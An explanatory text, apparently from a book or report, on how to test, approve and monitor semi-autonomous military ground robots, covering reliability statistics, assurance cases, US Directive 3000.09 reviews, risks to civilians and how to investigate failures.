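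Other signs appear in the robot's settings. Soldiers may have switched off the warning for unfamiliar conditions because it flagged 45 harmless objects on every mission. Their complaint is reasonable, and the developers should reduce the false warnings. Until then, the robot should stop marking targets whenever the warning is off.

The position and weather records may also show a robot working outside its stated limits. For example, a commander who is short of soldiers might move it from the trench line to a checkpoint and, when nothing goes wrong for a week, keep using it there. A week without incident is poor evidence of safety, because the software may have marked a dozen drivers as targets that an alert operator happened to reject. The army should either withdraw the robot or have it tested at checkpoints.

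## Testing a robot, approving it and following it in service

A commander who wants to move the example robot from its trench line to a checkpoint needs to know how often it will fail there. Trials can measure this for common failures. For rare and deadly ones, such as firing at the wrong person, an army can almost never run enough trials, so its decision also depends on engineering arguments, cautious first use and what it learns from accidents.

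### How many trials a claim needs

If the robot fails on a share p of its missions, and the missions are independent, its chance of completing n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually want a robot that bad to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 the answer is 298.1, which testers round up to 299. For small p, dividing three by p comes close enough.

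| Claim, at 95% confidence | Missions without a failure | Time for ten robots, one mission a day each |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 | 299 | 30 days |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 days |
| At most 1 in 200,000 | about 599,000 | 164 years |

The last row is for a failure that happens about once in the life of a fleet of 1,000 robots with 200 missions each. To support the claim that the failure is this rare, the army would need three times as many missions as the fleet will ever carry out.

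A good robot can easily fail such a test. One that fails on average once in 300 missions has a third of the failure rate allowed under the first claim, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need 473 missions to support the same claim.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a run of this length without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

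The formula also assumes that missions are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the result a great deal. If a team runs its 299 missions over ten days on one track, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how wet the ground is that day, the team has run closer to ten independent trials. Those support only a claim of at most one failure in four missions.

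### Failure rates too low to test

Airliners need software far more reliable than any in the table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that no test can establish such reliability. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

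Finding and removing faults doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which programmers corrected a program one bug at a time. Over six bugs, its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Running several separately written versions doesn't help either, because testing would take just as long to show that they almost never fail together.

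The argument is weaker for programs that make few decisions and that engineers can test quickly. The example robot's gun controller might handle ten fire commands on a mission. To support a claim of at most one wrong response in ten million commands, engineers need about 30 million simulated commands. A computer running 1,000 a second completes them in just over eight hours. Engineers also need a reliable way to tell which responses are wrong, and the simulated commands must resemble those of a real battle. The camera software is much harder to test this way, because nobody knows how to generate 30 million realistic scenes with a correct label for each.

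Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a reliability requirement low enough to verify by testing or give up proving reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even the safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

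The main reply is that testers seldom start with no knowledge of the system. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A company with no prior knowledge would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support this claim. If it is already 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and well-checked safety system can stop them, it needs 69 million. If it is only 10% confident, it needs 476 million. To keep the method cautious, Zhao and colleagues use the least favourable starting beliefs that fit the stated confidence.

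In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Littlewood and Strigini start from the chance that a program contains no faults. Engineers can plausibly believe that a program as short as the example robot's runtime monitor has none. Suppose they are 90% confident of this, and the monitor then completes a series of missions without a failure. The chance that it will complete an equally long series without a failure is at least 97%, however often a faulty monitor would fail. This holds whether the series is ten missions or 10,000. It is a good argument for increasing a robot's use in steps, each no longer than its record so far.

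Both replies depend on the starting 90%. That figure is usually based on the quality of the development work, but nobody has firmly established how much confidence good development work justifies. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and Littlewood and Strigini were still proposing experiments to check whether programs that meet such objectives are more likely to be free of faults. An optimistic supplier can therefore cut its testing by a factor of seven just by raising its initial confidence from 10% to 90%. A reviewer should ask how many of the supplier's earlier programs, developed in the same way, later turned out to have faults.

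In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such a number, and a team that does only what a standard requires may miss a chance to reduce a risk. This is reasonable advice for a robot, because its gun controller and camera software need quite different kinds of evidence.

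### Reliability growth

Early prototypes fail often, and engineers repair them as they go. The usual military model of this process is Crow-AMSAA, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency where he worked. In this model, the expected number of failures after t hours of testing is

N(t) = λt^β.

The robot's failure rate is constant if β is 1 and falls over time if β is below 1. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.6, the total number of failures by time t is t^0.6. The failure rate at time t is the slope of that curve, 0.6 × t^(−0.4), and the current mean time between failures (MTBF) is its reciprocal, t^0.4/0.6.

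| Hours of testing | Failures so far | Hours per failure so far | Current MTBF (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 16 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 166 | 30 | 50 |

The third column understates the robot's current reliability because it includes failures that engineers have since corrected. The model is most useful for planning. The example robot needs about 5,000 hours of testing to reach an MTBF of 50 hours. At the same rate of improvement, it would need about 2.5 million hours to reach an MTBF of 600 hours, which would let it complete 99% of its six-hour missions. A manager in that position should change the design instead of extending the tests.

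A test team can also record reliability growth when the robot hasn't improved. If it starts in deep mud and moves to a dry track in the second month, failures become rarer because the ground is easier. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. Companies count how often a human driver takes over, and that number tends to fall as the software improves. But it may also fall because drivers trust the car more and intervene less, even when they should.

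### What an update does to earlier evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that every version needs some road testing of its own. Suppose 50 of the example robots carry out 100 missions a day between them and get new software every two weeks. Each version then completes 1,400 missions before it is replaced. Even if none of those missions fails, the army can claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 470 missions, and no version stays in service long enough to support a claim of one in 1,000.

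Updating the software less often would give better statistics but leave known faults in place, and an army whose robots are losing to a new jammer can't wait for an update. Before the Department of Defense approves an autonomous weapon for use, reviewers must check that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. After each change, the department requires enough testing to confirm that critical safety features still work, with automated tests wherever feasible. If a change alters how the weapon moves from one state to another, for example from "waiting for contact" to "driving home", the whole system may need a new operational test.

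A practical compromise is to update the driving and camera software often but leave the runtime monitor unchanged, so that its record keeps growing. That record does not fully carry over to the updated robot because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a new main program makes different mistakes, and a monitor that stopped all the old ones may miss some of the new. This is another reason to repeat the fault-injection tests after every update, even when the monitor is unchanged.

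### Why robots pass trials and fail in battle

Ukrainian soldiers have probably taken more ground robots into combat than anyone else. A ground-robot commander called Nazar, of the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, says in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* that many models do well in trials and then fail on their first combat mission. He blames overheating electronics, weak components, longer routes and the heavy black soil, which clogs the running gear after rain. About 150 models are in use, and he says many don't suit the front.

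Nazar gives no failure counts, and a soldier who has had to abandon a robot under fire will remember it better than ten routine deliveries. But his explanation is plausible. If the example robot has an MTBF of 50 hours on a dry test track and ten hours in mud, its chance of completing a six-hour mission falls from 89% to 55%. A short trial would probably miss this problem, because the robot has a 90% chance of getting through one hour of mud without failing.

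Soldiers also replace electronics and other components to make the robots work. This may well save missions, but the modified robot differs from the one that was tested. The supplier should ask for a list of these changes, since it shows where the trials were too easy.

Testing a robot can be dangerous. On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous boat hit a rowing boat on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the test required the crew to disable the boat's anti-collision system. A reduced crew watched from another vessel just to the north. The rower jumped into the water moments before the impact, which destroyed the rowing boat.

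Testers may have good reason to switch off a safeguard, for instance to measure how a robot boat steers without it, but they then have to replace it, for example by using a closed stretch of water. Observers on another boat are a weak replacement. If the robot boat travels at ten metres a second and they notice a rower 100 metres ahead of it, they have ten seconds to understand the danger, send a stop command and let the boat slow down. The hazard analysis should treat being under test as one of the robot's normal conditions, just as the analysis for the Navy's boat in California should have covered being under tow.

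### The first-generation problem

Trials without bystanders can't answer the most important question, which is whether the robot will harm bystanders by mistake. Lin and colleagues call this the first-generation problem, because convincing evidence that a risk is unacceptable may come only after the first users or bystanders have been harmed. They concede that an army might not learn how dangerous its robots are until people have died.

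Lin and colleagues propose long and varied testing in stages. The robots would start in artificial settings without people, pass a series of harder tests, and meet civilians only at the end. Lin and colleagues would accept deployment once testing indicates that the robots' mistakes are, on average, no worse than those of "the typical human soldier". They also suggest starting deployment in areas of heavy fighting that civilians have left, although such areas are seldom completely empty of civilians.

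It is hard to show that a robot shoots the wrong person no more often than soldiers do. The army would need to know the soldiers' error rate per encounter in comparable conditions, but armies rarely know how many encounters ended without a shot. Suppose soldiers shot the wrong person in one of every 10,000 encounters with civilians. To show that the robot does no worse, the army would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. It could stage some with actors and use recorded scenes for others, but actors know that nobody will shoot them, so they move differently from civilians in real danger.

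A lower average error rate can also leave some civilians in more danger. A robot might make half as many mistakes as soldiers do, but make nearly all of them with people who carry long tools, putting farmers at greater risk than before. And if robots are cheap enough for an army to put them on ten times as many roads, civilians will suffer ten times as many mistakes at the same rate per encounter.

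The people who bear this risk mostly have no say in it. Soldiers usually can't refuse to work beside a robot, but they have joined an organisation that is meant to look after them. Civilians near the front have not agreed to anything. Lin and colleagues argue that the law of war gives civilians no right to know exactly what risks they face. They also say that civilians need not accept the same dangers as soldiers, and that using robots would be wrong if they endangered civilians more than human soldiers do. The army should therefore compare robots with soldiers separately for civilians and for its own troops, because a combined count could make a robot look like an improvement if it saved ten of its own side but killed five more villagers.

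A fair comparison should also include an unarmed version of the robot. The example robot replaces a soldier who carries ammunition and fires from behind a wall, but an army could send the same vehicle without its gun. If the unarmed version saves nearly as many soldiers, the added benefit of the gun has to be large enough to justify the extra risk.

### The assurance case

Since no single test settles whether a robot is acceptable, reviewers need the evidence in one connected argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues define an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies some key property of a system, such as its safety. It starts with a claim about a stated use and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check. For the example robot the main claim might be: "This robot is acceptably safe for carrying supplies and marking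 armoured vehicles around the mapped trench line, in daylight." Part of the argument might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires only on the operator's command | Proof of the gun controller's code, tests of both relays | Water reaches both relays at once |
| The robot stops inside its permitted area | Brake tests on the worst ground, planted faults | The army moves it to steeper ground |
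| The operator rejects most false marks | Trials with planted false alarms | One operator gets ten robots instead of one |
| A captured robot doesn't endanger the others | Separate keys, a paid team's attempt to extract them | The supplier stores a master secret in each robot |

Suppliers are most tempted to leave out the last column. The regulators at Abeywickrama's workshop wanted a case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and to cover fallback modes and foreseeable misuse by operators. They also wanted the work to begin early in the design, with more evidence for robots with more complex tasks.

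An assurance case can be well organised and still one-sided, because the people who write it usually want approval. A reviewer should pick one claim, trace it to the raw test records, and check that the version number on those records matches the software in the robot. Better still, the army can pay a separate team to look for reasons why the case is wrong. Farrell and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the assurance of autonomous systems remains an unsolved problem, and that much current practice copies methods for conventional machines.

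### Senior review in the United States

Directive 3000.09 requires approval for American autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The first review covers the design and the test plans, including the risks to people and objects that are not targets. The second covers the results of tests under realistic conditions, operator training, the legal review and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

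The example robot would skip both reviews because it is semi-autonomous. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles are also exempt if they attack only equipment. So are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The programme has to record why an exemption applies, and the robot still has to go through realistic testing.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The Department of Defense doesn't define "substantially". If engineers retrain a robot's camera program every month, they change its algorithm each time, but probably no single change would look large enough to require a new review. After two years, the robot might have little in common with the approved one. Reviewers could deal with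 this by comparing each version with the approved one instead of the previous one.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from those that buy weapons, does much of the independent checking. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes, and sets rules for collecting data once weapons are in service. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Its duties under the directive stayed the same while the number of robots was growing. The armed services test weapons themselves, but they also want the weapons they have paid for, so losing outside testers matters most when a programme is late.

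### One error in many robots

A robot might perform as well as a soldier on average and still be more dangerous. Scharre argues that the damage a faulty autonomous system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each engagement and waits for an operator, but a fully autonomous one may continue until it runs out of ammunition. Others of the same type may be making the same mistake elsewhere.

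Suppose 100 robots that choose their own targets get an update that makes them mistake a common farm trailer for a rocket launcher. Each sees such a trailer twice an hour, and headquarters needs 30 minutes to notice and stop them all. By then they have attacked 100 trailers. A hundred soldiers might make the same number of mistakes in a year, but their commander would hear about the first few mistakes and could warn the other soldiers.

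Scharre accepts that people make fatal mistakes and commit atrocities, and that autonomous systems may outperform them in ordinary conditions. A critic could add that several people can also make the same error. At Minab, one wrong database entry went uncorrected through several reviews, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same software. An operator is therefore a weaker fail-safe than Scharre's argument requires. If operators approved one in five of the wrong marks on the trailers, they would still attack 20 trailers.

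Identical robots also have an advantage, since one correction can fix them all, while an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. But this helps only after somebody has noticed the fault, so the best answer to Scharre is to limit how much can go wrong before then. If the army had given the update to five robots first, they would have attacked about five trailers in those 30 minutes. Requiring each robot to stop after one engagement until a person has looked at the result would limit the damage further, though it would make the robot useless against a large attack.

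Scharre also doubts that better testing can remove the risk, because a complex system can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can test. He prefers to combine people and machines wherever possible. This is persuasive for the example robot, which has time to wait for an answer, but less so for a defence against missiles that arrive within seconds.

### Following the robot in service

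Approval rests on predictions, so the army should decide beforehand, in writing, what would prove them wrong. Otherwise someone will find a reason to excuse each failure separately. If the army approved the example robot on a claim of at most one serious failure in 1,000 missions, it should expect about one in the first 1,000. Even at that rate, chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time and four or more about 2% of the time. A sensible rule would be to investigate at three and withdraw the robots at four.

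The records have to include the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that either lets a vehicle continue or intervenes, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They show that a log which only counts failures can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. For the example robot, four needless stops and four collisions the monitor failed to prevent would each appear as "four failures".

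Needless stops are also hard to recognise, because when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how investigators use data from just before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The reconstruction depends on a model of how the robot and the people around it would have moved, so the army should keep the original recordings in case a better model becomes available.

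### Finding out why a robot failed

On 31 August 2025 an American MQ-9A Reaper, a large armed drone, crashed in US Central Command's region. Its pilot was controlling it from a squadron based in South Dakota. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft had cost $23.6 million. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) attributes the crash to chafed wires inside the fuel control unit, rather than to jamming or enemy fire. The unit could no longer regulate the flow, and the engine was starved of fuel. This explanation is more useful to other operators than the brief one given for the YFQ-42A crash because it names a part that mechanics can inspect, but the public had to wait almost a year for it.

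Investigators separate such causes by asking what each would have left behind. For the example robot, they might compare these:

| Suspected cause | What the records should show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part | Temperature, current or fuel flow changes before anything else | Examine the wreck and other robots of the same age |
| Software fault | Commands and sensor readings are correct, but the program responds wrongly | Replay the same inputs in a simulator |
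| Jamming | Strong reception without readable messages | Ask whether nearby robots lost contact too |
| False satellite signals | The satellite position moves away from the one the tracks and gyroscope give | Recalculate the route without satellites |
| Takeover | The robot obeys commands that its operator's unit never sent | Compare the logs of the robot and the control unit |
| Misreading | Everything works, but the mark or the decision to fire is wrong | Show the same pictures to people who don't know the outcome |

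The last check matters because anyone who already knows that the man with the long tool was a farmer will think the picture obviously shows one. Investigators should also look at the order of events. If the driving program crashed two seconds before the radio went silent, jamming probably didn't cause the crash.

A failure often has two causes. If a jammer cuts the link while the robot is reversing, and the old fault in the driving program then stops it, the enemy and the programmer have both contributed. A unit that records only "jamming" will ask for better radios, and the fault will stay in every robot. Early descriptions of a failure also tend to last. In December 2008 Lin and colleagues still described the gun that killed nine soldiers at Lohatla as a semi-autonomous robotic cannon, although its crew had set it to manual and investigators had blamed a mechanical failure.

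Military investigators often have no wreck to examine, because it lies behind enemy lines or the enemy has taken it away. The robot should therefore transmit a short summary of its condition while it still can. A hundred bytes a second, enough for its position, speed, temperatures and last command, add up to only about two megabytes in a six-hour mission. If investigators have neither the wreck nor this data, they should record the cause as "unknown". If a brake fault causes ten of 50 losses, nobody recovers those ten robots, and the unit attributes every missing robot to enemy fire, the fault will never appear in its statistics.
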